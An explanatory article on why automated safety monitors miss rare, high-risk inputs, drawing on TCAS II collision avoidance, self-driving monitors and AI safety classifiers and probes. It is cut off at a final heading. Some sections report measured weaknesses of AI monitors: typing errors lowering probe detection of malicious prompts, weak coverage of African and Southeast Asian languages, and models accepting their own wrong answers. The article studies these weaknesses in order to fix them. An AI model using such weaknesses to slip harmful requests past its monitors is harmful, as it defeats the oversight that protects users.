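# Blind spots of automated safety monitors for rare, high-risk inputs

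## What a safety monitor does and why average accuracy hides rare dangers

A safety monitor is an automatic component that watches another system or its surroundings and warns, blocks or intervenes when it detects danger. It can monitor an aircraft, a car, a machine-learning model, or the requests that users send to such a model. Engineers add monitors where they cannot expect to remove every fault in advance. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) review the monitors that guard camera and sensor software in machines such as self-driving cars and drones. They describe a monitor's job as checking whether the system has broken a stated safety property and triggering a corrective action if it has.

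Nearly all of a monitor's inputs are harmless, and the few dangerous ones are not all alike. Developers tune a monitor on typical inputs and then judge it by its average performance. That average can be excellent even when the monitor misses the cases that do the most damage. Two monitors, one from aviation and one from AI, show how this happens.

### How TCAS II works

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS II, warns airline pilots of an impending mid-air collision. It is the last of several protections. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), explains that airspace design and flight planning come first. For example, eastbound flights take odd altitudes and westbound flights take even ones. Air traffic controllers, or pilots watching for other aircraft, handle most of the remaining conflicts, and TCAS II covers roughly the final minute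 before a collision. According to Suchy's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (2024), about 30,000 aircraft carry it. The European Union (2025) requires TCAS II or its successor on turbine aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers.

Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio signal with a coded reply. TCAS II sends signals to the transponders around it, about once a second when another aircraft is close. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in its booklet on TCAS II how the system uses the replies. Each reply gives the distance to the other aircraft and usually its altitude, and successive replies show how fast the two aircraft are closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives tau, the approximate number of seconds until the aircraft are nearest each other. A second calculation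 does the same for altitude.

TCAS II issues an alert only when the time to closest approach and the time to equal altitude both fall below a limit. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the limits are 40 seconds for a first alert and 25 for a second. If two aircraft in that band close at 480 knots while converging in altitude, the pilots hear a traffic advisory at 5.3 nautical miles, when 40 seconds remain. This alert is their cue to look for the other aircraft and get ready. At 3.3 nautical miles, with 25 seconds left, they get a resolution advisory, a vertical speed instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". To choose it, the software projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allows the pilot five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that still gives enough room. If the other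 aircraft also has TCAS II, the two units coordinate by data link to avoid sending both aircraft in the same vertical direction.

Tau alone can miss a slow approach. An aircraft half a nautical mile behind and closing at 30 knots has a tau of 60 seconds, and it could come much closer without setting off either alert. The designers therefore added a fixed distance, 0.55 nautical miles for a resolution advisory in this altitude band, within which the horizontal test is met at any closing speed. TCAS II still withholds resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, and it gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, because such an aircraft can't answer the interrogation.

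### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The second monitor guards a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. A company that offers such a model to the public may screen requests with a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The classifier scores how dangerous each new request looks, and if the score is above a chosen threshold, the software blocks the request or sends it on for a closer check. An activation probe is a small classifier that detects a particular kind of content by reading the language model's internal numerical states instead of the text. The language model computes those states anyway, so a probe adds little computation.

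Both monitors reduce a complicated situation to a number and compare it with a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alert. (TCAS II instead alerts below its threshold, because fewer seconds mean more danger.) A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous case that raises no alert, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous cases missed. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert on a harmless case. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The FAA notes that in TCAS II, longer warning times protect more airspace around the aircraft but also tend to produce more unnecessary alerts.

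Aviation distinguishes false alarms from nuisance alarms. Under the international definitions that Suchy reproduces, an advisory is "false" if it rests on bad tracking data or a malfunction, and a "nuisance" if the equipment worked as specified but there was no risk of collision. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation, a resolution advisory above roughly 10,000 feet is a nuisance unless the two aircraft, without the system, would at some point have been within 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically of each other. Pilots cannot judge this in the cockpit because it takes recorded data and hindsight, so they have to follow the advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

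Airline data in the same guide show that crews on short and medium routes get a traffic advisory, which prompts them to look out of the window, about once in 14 flights. They get a resolution advisory, which orders them to climb or descend, about once in 3,000. Crews can tolerate frequent prompts to look, but could hardly tolerate orders to change altitude that often. According to the FAA, earlier collision-avoidance designs worked properly in staged encounters, but the regulator and the airlines concluded that they would set off so many unnecessary alarms around busy airports that crews would stop trusting them.

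### Why a rare danger is not a small one

A rare condition is a nameable kind of input that seldom occurs, such as a stopped school bus in front of a self-driving car or a very long document in a request to a language model. It is a blind spot if the monitor's miss rate on it is far above the monitor's average miss rate. Blind spots turn up in ordinary use, without anyone looking for them, which makes them a separate problem from deliberate attempts to evade monitors.

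How much a blind spot matters depends on three quantities. Write $f_c$ for the number of dangerous cases of kind $c$ that occur, $m_c$ for the miss rate on that kind, and $s_c$ for the severity, meaning the average harm from one miss. The harm that remains with the monitor in place is

$$H = \sum_c f_c \, m_c \, s_c .$$

A kind of danger with a low $f_c$ is rare, but the product can still be high if the other two factors are large enough.

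Suppose a monitor sees 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Of the dangerous inputs, 980 are a common kind, and the monitor misses 1% of them. The other 20 are a rare kind that does ten times as much harm, and the monitor misses half of them.

| Kind of danger | Cases | Miss rate | Missed | Harm per miss | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 980 | 1% | 9.8 | 1 | 9.8 |
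| Rare | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2% | 19.8 | | 109.8 |

The monitor catches 98% of all dangers, but the rare kind, which makes up 2% of the dangerous cases, causes 100 of the 109.8 units of remaining harm, or about 91%. This figure assumes that rare dangers are ten times as severe as common ones. If they were equally severe, the rare kind would still cause about half the remaining harm.

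The average is also a poor guide to which improvements to make. Suppose one improvement halves the miss rate on the common kind, from 1% to 0.5%, and another halves it on the rare kind, from 50% to 25%. Either one raises the overall catch rate from 98.0% to 98.5%, so the two look equal by that measure. But the first removes about 4% of the remaining harm, and the second about 46%.

The formula gives a lower bound on the damage because it assumes that dangers the monitor catches cause none. EUROCONTROL checked radar recordings and found that pilots were following only 55% of initial resolution advisories correctly eight seconds after the alert. Others responded too weakly, too strongly or in the wrong direction. An alert that nobody acts on correctly can lead to as much damage as a missed danger.

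The table also leaves out the 999,000 harmless inputs. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would wrongly flag about 999 of them, while correctly flagging 980 dangerous inputs. About half of all alerts would therefore be false, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of harmless inputs and 98% of dangerous ones.

The cause is the base rate, which is how often dangerous cases occur among all the cases the monitor sees. With base rate $p$, overall miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $a$, the share of alerts that are true is

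$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)\,a} .$$

Here $p$ is one in a thousand. About 91% of the same monitor's alerts would be true in a setting where one input in 100 is dangerous, but only about 1% would be true where one in 100,000 is.

Plain accuracy, the share of all inputs that a monitor judges correctly, is an even worse summary. The monitor in the example makes about 1,019 errors in a million inputs, counting both misses and false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alert would make exactly 1,000, so its accuracy would be slightly higher.

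Low base rates cause the most trouble when a detector targets only the rare kind. A second detector built for those 20 cases might catch all of them, but with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. For half its alarms to be true, its false-alarm rate would have to be fifty times lower.

Real base rates can be lower still. Katz and colleagues put the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours, while EUROCONTROL counts one resolution advisory per 7,250 flight hours in core European airspace. The collision rate includes only the accidents that still happen with TCAS II in service, not those that advisories prevented, and the two figures also cover different regions. Dividing one by the other therefore can't show that nearly every advisory is a false alarm.

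### Rare, extreme and unfamiliar

Engineers often call rare dangers "edge cases", a phrase with two meanings. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, points out that in general use it refers to a problem in some extreme situation, while in the self-driving industry it has come to mean a rare or unusual situation, extreme or not. Near-extreme situations can also be common. On busy routes, airliners routinely pass head-on at cruising speed, a thousand feet apart in height. They can close at more than 900 knots, not far from the 1,200 knots that the collision-avoidance system TCAS II can handle.

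Koopman's own example, by contrast, contains nothing extreme. A person stands at a stop sign with a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding a loose pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent set of training data includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but this combination of them is unusual.

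Koopman objects to companies that use "edge case" as an excuse, as though a rare failure were a minor one. In terms of the sum above, they report $f_c$ and leave out $m_c$ and $s_c$. He proposes defining an edge case as anything the training data under-represent, however common it is on the road. For example, winter coats are an edge case for a system that learned to recognise people in summer.

This is close to what researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a monitor was built on and those it receives in use. It can affect hand-written monitors as well as trained ones. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS II still relies on assumptions about traffic density and aircraft performance that suited the 1990s, and that nuisance alerts have become frequent as air traffic around airports has increased.

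Koopman goes further, holding that any mistake a self-driving vehicle makes without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case. That seems too strong. The definition can be used to label a failure afterwards, but it doesn't help find the next one. It also conflicts with Ferreira and colleagues' point that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. Even the best vision models make errors on images much like those they were trained on. Unfamiliarity is a good reason to suspect a blind spot, but only the miss rate on the named condition can confirm it.

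Measuring that rate, or any incident rate, requires a count of exposure, which is the number of times a system meets a given condition. This count is the denominator, and the choice of denominator can change how two groups compare. In EUROCONTROL's airline data, long-haul crews get a resolution advisory once in about 1,050 flights, nearly three times as often as crews on shorter routes. But a long-haul flight lasts several times as long, so the difference may disappear or reverse when measured per hour in the air.

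The number of missed dangers also grows with use. The monitor in the worked example misses 10 dangers of the rare kind in a million inputs and 10,000 in a billion, though its miss rate and 98% score stay the same. Koopman expects the same of robotaxis, since more vehicles in more cities will meet more unusual situations. He adds that there are a huge number of rare conditions, and although each is too infrequent to have appeared in the training data, together they are too frequent to ignore.

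## Why monitors miss rare cases

Investigators need to find the cause of a miss before changing the monitor, because a fix for one cause often does nothing for another. More training examples can't help if the monitor's sensor doesn't register the danger, and lowering the alert threshold helps little if the monitor scores the dangerous case below thousands of harmless ones. Five causes recur in research on aircraft, cars and AI systems, and one miss can have several of them. To tell them apart, investigators need a record of the input the monitor received, the score it computed, and any rule that suppressed its alert.

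### The information never reaches the monitor

TCAS II can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and no change to its alert limits would help.

Partial information is harder to recognise. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency brake that senses obstacles with a laser. The car should stop for a pedestrian but slow down only slightly for another moving vehicle, and it can't tell the two apart from the laser signal. Engineers could make the car stop for every object, but it would then stop too often to be of much use. Otherwise, they have to accept that it will sometimes brake too gently for a person.

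If a dangerous case and a harmless case produce identical inputs, any monitor must give them identical scores. At best, it can determine what share of cases with that input are dangerous. If that share is 1 in 10,000, the monitor must raise 9,999 false alarms to catch the one dangerous case.

Information can also be lost between the sensor and the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues mention driving software trained on a fixed list of object types that didn't include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the camera records it, but the software has no correct label for it. A monitor that receives only the software's list of objects therefore can't tell that a dog is there. Likewise, a classifier that receives only a user's latest message can't consider earlier ones.

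To check whether a monitor missed a case because its input lacked the necessary information, an investigator can show a competent person only that input. If that person can't tell the missed case from harmless ones, the information is probably missing. People can't interpret some inputs, such as the internal states of a language model. For those, the investigator can search the logs for harmless cases with nearly identical inputs, or train a much more capable model on the same inputs and see whether it does better.

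### Too few training examples

Engineers train a classifier by adjusting it repeatedly to lower its average error on labelled examples. If a share $q$ of the examples comes from a rare condition, the average error is

$$E = (1-q)\,E_{\text{common}} + q\,E_{\text{rare}} .$$

A condition that makes up 0.01% of the data appears in 100 of every million examples. A classifier that gets all 100 wrong has an average error only 0.01 percentage points higher than if it got them all right. If learning the condition causes 101 new errors among the other 999,900 examples, a classifier that ignores the condition has the lower average error.

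A monitor can still learn to detect a condition that appears in only one of every 10,000 training examples. Most training procedures penalise confident errors more than hesitant ones, and a large network may have room to learn the rare examples without getting worse at the common ones. But engineers can easily overlook a failure to learn them, because a test set of 10,000 examples drawn from the same data contains one example of the condition on average, and about 37% of such sets contain none.

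A condition can be rare in the training data but common in use. Typing errors are one example for activation probes. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) cite an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or faulty grammar. The three researchers, who work at the AI security company Zenity, trained a probe to separate malicious messages from harmless ones, using 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. The probe read the internal state of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B only at the end of the user's message.

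They then altered the test messages to imitate hurried typing, with an average of 3.3 character edits each, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or a question mark with a full stop. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 97.4% of the original malicious messages but only 85.4% of the altered ones. Its miss rate therefore rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%. Yet the AUC, a common summary score that measures the probability that a random malicious message scores higher than a random harmless one, fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

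Typing errors mostly did not disrupt the language models' responses. A separate model compared 594 pairs of responses to clean and altered messages and judged that the intended meaning had survived in 94.6% of them. But a typing error rotates the model's internal state at that point, a list of numbers, by 43 to 56 degrees. The effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Errors in the last few words can therefore affect a probe that reads only the end of the message. Probes that combined readings from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point.

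When David and colleagues added typing errors to the training data, detection on the altered messages rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the loss. This supports the explanation that the training data had too few such examples. But they did even better without any such examples by appending about 30 fixed tokens to the message and reading the internal state after them, which reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Reading the internal state at a poor position therefore contributed at least as much to the loss as the training data did.

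The edits were a stress test and don't represent how people really type, and David and colleagues tested the probes on only one language model. They found a much larger gap, unrelated to typing, when they tested the probe on a dataset left out of its training. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught an average of only 38.9% of malicious messages across the seven datasets that contained both malicious and non-malicious messages. A probe trained on short texts may also fail on very long ones.

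Languages allow a more direct comparison between well and poorly represented conditions. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used the language model Grok 3 to write about 1,000 English test prompts for each of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and isiZulu. They machine-translated the prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Roughly half of the prompts were harmful requests. In the African languages, nearly half of the dedicated safety classifiers scored 53.1% or lower on weighted F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50%.

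The Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while other classifiers flagged too many harmless ones. By contrast, a general-purpose model with extra training in African languages averaged 90.6%. Azime and colleagues also trained a small classifier on their own data and found it competitive with models up to 30 times its size. Both results suggest that the poor scores came from missing training examples rather than from any inherent difficulty of the languages. The small classifier had an advantage, though, because the same process produced its training and test prompts.

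The condition that makes a monitor miss cases is easy to misidentify. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) compared 20 safety classifiers on English and Southeast Asian languages, using a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many dangers a classifier catches and how many of its alerts are correct. When the classifiers judged language-model responses, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. On responses that depended on local culture, the average fell by 21.0 points in English and 21.2 in the regional languages, so translating everything into English would not have removed this larger gap.

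Safeguards are not always weaker in less common languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested how language models respond to harmful requests without a separate monitor, and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

A lack of training examples may be the cause of a miss when the training data contain few similar cases and people can label the missed case correctly from the same input the monitor received. Retraining the monitor on more cases of that kind gives stronger evidence. If it then misses a smaller share of new cases of the same kind, at the same false-alarm rate, the lack of examples was at least part of the problem.

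### A threshold or rule set for typical traffic

Sometimes the monitor does separate dangerous from harmless cases, but its threshold is in the wrong place. The right place depends on what each kind of error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a case is dangerous, given everything the monitor knows about it. An alert has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, because it is a false alarm with probability $1-p$. Raising no alert has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. An alert is the cheaper choice when $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ exceeds $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, which rearranges to

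$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}} .$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the monitor should alert when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the monitor should alert when the probability of danger is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. For inputs at that threshold, alerting raises 1,000 false alarms for each danger it catches, and the total harm of those false alarms equals the harm of the miss it prevents.

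The formula assumes that a correct alert prevents all the harm and has no cost. If alerts prevent only half the harm, the formula should use half of $C_{\text{miss}}$, which raises the threshold in this example to about 0.2%. The cost of a false alarm also isn't fixed, because each additional one makes people trust the true alerts less. Operators who want a very low threshold therefore need a low-cost response, such as a second automatic check.

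The rule also requires $p$ to be accurate. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 2% of the cases it scores at 2% are dangerous. A monitor can be calibrated across its traffic as a whole but badly miscalibrated in a rare condition. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and the monitor assigns a score of 0.05% to all the cases below. Losses are measured in false alarms, and a miss counts as 1,000.

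| Cases scored at 0.05% | Number | Dangerous | Cost without alerts | Cost with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical traffic | 100,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 99,950 |
| Rare condition | 100 | 2 | 2,000 | 98 |
| Together | 100,100 | 52 | 52,000 | 100,048 |

In the rare condition, 2% of cases are dangerous, but the score indicates only 0.05%, which is below the 0.1% threshold. A calibration check on the pooled data finds nothing wrong because the danger rate there is 0.052%, close to the score. Lowering the threshold for all traffic would catch the two dangerous cases but increase total cost by about 48,000 units. Using a separate threshold for the rare condition would reduce total cost by 1,902 units.

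Safety classifiers can learn to give text a higher danger score just because it is in a non-Latin script. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual safety classifier whose training data was designed to remove this shortcut. The shortcut causes false alarms on harmless text in Arabic or Hindi, and an operator who raised the overall threshold to get rid of them would miss more dangerous text in English.

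In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) shows how re-tuning a threshold can reveal whether misses come from scores being on different scales. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers, on mathematics answers from a large and a small version of Llama. With one fixed threshold for both, the large model's wrong answers passed more often than the small model's in 16 of the 19 cases. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the large model's wrong answers passed more often in only 9 of the 19 cases, which is what chance would give. Adjusting the threshold was enough to correct for the difference in scale.

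In the typing-error experiment, David and colleagues could not restore the original detection rate at the same false-alarm rate by moving the threshold. To test whether the threshold is the problem, an investigator can collect labelled dangerous and harmless cases from the rare condition and choose a new threshold that gives the usual false-alarm rate within that condition. If the miss rate drops close to the monitor's average, the old threshold was the problem. If it stays high, the scores no longer separate dangerous from harmless cases, and the cause lies in the inputs or the training. With only a handful of labelled cases, the result may be too uncertain to decide.

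An inhibit rule acts as an alert threshold that no score can exceed in specified circumstances. TCAS II withholds resolution advisories near the ground, where an order to descend could itself be dangerous, and the January 2025 mid-air collision near Washington happened at a height where this rule applies. This cause is the easiest to confirm, because the log contains a score that should have triggered an alert, or a replay without the rule produces one. Under the cost formula, an inhibit rule makes sense only if false alarms in those circumstances are extremely harmful or danger is extremely unlikely. Either condition can stop being true when traffic changes, even if the software stays the same.

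### Weaknesses shared with the monitored system

Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous error in 1% of cases and its monitor misses 2% of dangers. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through in 0.02% of cases. But if the monitor tends to fail in the same situations as the system, it might miss half of those errors, and a dangerous error would get through in 0.5% of cases, twenty-five times as often.

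Improving the monitored system can make this problem worse. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated car driven by a neural network and a separate monitor that could apply the emergency brake. The monitor used its own laser sensor and no machine learning, so it shared neither inputs nor training data with the network. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version on the same 2,400 combinations of route, traffic and random seed.

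Each version of the driving network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed each recorded drive with the monitor connected, letting the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, and counted how many of the same crashes it prevented. The table compares the two safest versions, from the second and fifth stages of training. Each cell lists the second-stage result first.

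| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four settings, further training made the network safer on its own but made the car with its monitor more dangerous. In the setting with twice the vehicles, the network alone had 26% fewer crashes, but the car with its monitor had 18% more. The network had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were too hard for the monitor. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes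 per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. The simulated car was extremely unsafe, and the results come from one training process. The experiment also did not account for crashes that the monitor might cause by braking unnecessarily. Even so, the result shows that we cannot measure a monitor's miss rate once and assume it stays the same through later updates to the system.

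Software tests show a similar pattern. Iyengar compared programs written by 17 language models, using a basic set of tests as the monitor and a more extensive set to establish which programs were correct. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Strong models make fewer errors, but those errors are harder to catch with a fixed set of tests.

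When one language model monitors another, similar training may give them similar weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company.

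Adding more models to the panel therefore brings less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi} .$$

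Nine judges with a measured correlation of 0.391 provide about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. The items were sentences from a collection chosen to study human disagreement, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

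A model is an especially poor monitor of its own output. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each checker was in general and how convincing each model's errors were.

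Using a model from another company may not prevent shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two large models from different families had an error consistency of 0.78, where 1 means they err on exactly the same claims and 0 means their errors overlap only as much as chance would predict. Two models of different sizes from the same family scored 0.52.

Other evidence suggests that models share fewer of their errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when three leading models checked AI agents' work, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. That may still be more than chance, since two checkers that each erred independently on a fifth of the cases would share about 11% of their combined errors. But one checker could still catch much of what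 another misses. Iyengar found that taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one improved results by up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, but made almost no difference on mathematics. All these studies measure errors on questions or tasks, not how strongly safety classifiers share misses with the models they guard. An operator has to measure that on the pair in use.

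To check whether a monitor shares weaknesses with the system it monitors, the operator collects recent failures of that system that were found independently of the monitor, such as through user complaints or human review. The operator then compares the monitor's miss rate on those failures with its miss rate on a standard test set. A much higher rate on the real failures points to shared weaknesses, and a rise in that rate after an update to the monitored system is a particularly clear warning.

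### Detecting the unfamiliar instead of the dangerous

Many monitors for machine-learning systems measure how much an input differs from the training data and raise an alert if it differs greatly. Engineers can build these monitors without examples of failures. But systems also fail on inputs that resemble the training data. Ferreira and colleagues put the error rate of the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at about 9%.

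In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether novelty detectors can predict when an object detector will miss people. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs similar to those it was trained on. It found 64.3% of the people in them. They labeled a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person. Three novelty detectors then scored each photograph by how unusual YOLOv8's internal readings were.

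The novelty detectors were almost useless on these familiar pictures. They scored an unsafe photograph as more unusual than a safe one between 52.5% and 54.3% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a predictor on labelled examples of YOLOv8's successes and failures. It compares YOLOv8's internal readings with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and it reached 92.9% on the same measure. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, YOLOv8 had found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the predictor accepted as safe. For the novelty detectors, the figure was about 65%, hardly better than accepting every picture.

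The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the novelty detectors never saw a labelled failure. But labels alone don't explain the gap, since a simpler predictor with the same labels but only DINO's readings reached 69.1%. Part of the new predictor's success may come from recognising crowded scenes, because a photograph with many people is more likely to include one the detector missed.

Novelty is more informative when the inputs are unfamiliar. On cartoons, sketches, paintings and three other unfamiliar kinds of picture, two of the three novelty detectors rose to between 66% and 69%, while the trained predictor fell to 80.3%. One novelty detector did better than the trained predictor on sketches, and another did better on pictures of handmade objects. None of these monitors made the object detector safe to use on such pictures. Even among the pictures that the trained predictor accepted,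 YOLOv8 found only 34.2% of the people on average. The paper's conclusion gives this figure as 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of picture, but its results table supports that only for the familiar ones.

To test whether a monitor detects failures or only unfamiliar inputs, evaluators can label each case in a sample by whether the input was unfamiliar and whether the monitored system failed. They can then compare the monitor's scores for failures and successes among the familiar inputs. If the scores are about the same, the monitor is measuring novelty. It may still be useful as a warning that conditions have changed, but operators can't use it to identify which familiar-looking cases have gone wrong.

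## Learning from accidents in aircraft and cars

To diagnose a safety monitor's failure, investigators need to know what the monitor received, what it computed and which rules applied. Aircraft and many cars carry recorders that can preserve this evidence in a crash. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published final reports on a mid-air collision near Washington and on two car crashes in Texas and Pennsylvania. In all three, automatic safety systems warned too weakly, too late or not at all, and the investigators did not trace the failure to a broken part.

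An investigator can work through such an event in five steps:

1. Rebuild the timeline, to the second where possible, and check each recorder against the others.
2. Establish what the monitor sensed and whether it worked as designed. If it did, repairing or replacing the unit won't help, because an identical unit would stay silent too.
3. Find the rule or threshold that kept it silent, and learn why its designers chose it.
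4. Rerun the event with changed logic, after checking that the unchanged logic reproduces what really happened.
5. Search past data for near misses, to learn how often the same condition arose without causing harm.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), covers route design, radio procedures and staffing as well as the collision-avoidance equipment.

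Homendy (2026), the agency's chairwoman, told a Senate committee in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that about five minutes before the collision, the tower controller asked the jet's crew to land on a different runway, which meant circling to reach it. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor pilot answered that he had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. The jet was one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south in the dark, so the helicopter crew may have been watching another one.

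Even the heights of the two aircraft took some work to establish. The helicopter's flight recorder had a channel labelled "barometric altitude", but the NTSB found that its pressure readings had not been corrected for local weather. Even after correction, they were still about 100 feet too low, so the investigators used the radio altimeters, which time a radio signal reflected from the surface below. The two aircraft's altimeters agreed to within 10 feet at impact, and the investigators put the collision at 278 feet above sea level.

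The Army then flew three similar helicopters with cameras on the pilots' chests, and all three barometric altimeters read low. Several errors, each within its permitted tolerance, could add up to the whole difference. The accident helicopter's transponder also took its height from a barometric altimeter, so it probably sent other aircraft a height that was too low.

The jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, could detect the helicopter, so the blind spot did not come from a missing signal. The helicopter was not broadcasting its satellite position, although it had the equipment to do so, but its transponder was answering interrogations. These replies gave TCAS II the helicopter's distance, approximate direction and reported height. Wagner (2026), the engineer who led the NTSB's work on the aircraft's systems, reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight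 5342* that TCAS II "worked as designed". The crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory followed.

That difference mattered because the airline had adopted FAA guidance that prohibits crews from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone, as the NTSB (2026) summarised it at its board meeting. A resolution advisory takes priority even over the controller's instructions.

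The helicopter was difficult to find by eye. The spoken part of the advisory is "Traffic, Traffic", so a pilot has to check a display to know where to look. The NTSB reconstructed the view from the jet's cockpit and found that the helicopter was less than one degree across for most of the time, and hard to distinguish from the city lights until about ten seconds before the collision. In the simulated view, it became obvious only 1.3 seconds before impact.

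### Why TCAS II withholds orders near the ground

TCAS II issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground in descent or below 1,100 feet in a climb, and the jet was under that limit.

Designers chose the limits to reduce nuisance alerts. According to the NTSB, they did so because aircraft waiting on the ground to take off had triggered resolution advisories in arriving aircraft under the original limits. An order to climb would make the arriving crew abandon a normal landing. Newer transponders, known as Mode S, can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground or in the air, which makes it possible to prevent these alerts, but nobody lowered the limits afterwards.

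Some of the restrictions have another justification, which is to keep aircraft from hitting the ground. Below about 1,450 feet, TCAS II no longer issues orders to increase a descent, and below about 1,100 feet it issues no descent orders at all. Better information about parked aircraft wouldn't reduce the danger of descending that low. Climb orders don't carry this risk, so an engineer reviewing the rule would do well to consider each type of order separately.

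The rule also made safety near the ground depend on controllers, routes that kept traffic apart and pilots looking out of the window. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the helicopter route allowed flights directly beneath an active approach path without sufficient protection against a collision. TCAS II's silence near the ground might have been tolerable at an airport with no such route, but at this one helicopters and landing aircraft came close together at the heights where it was silent.

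### What different equipment would have done

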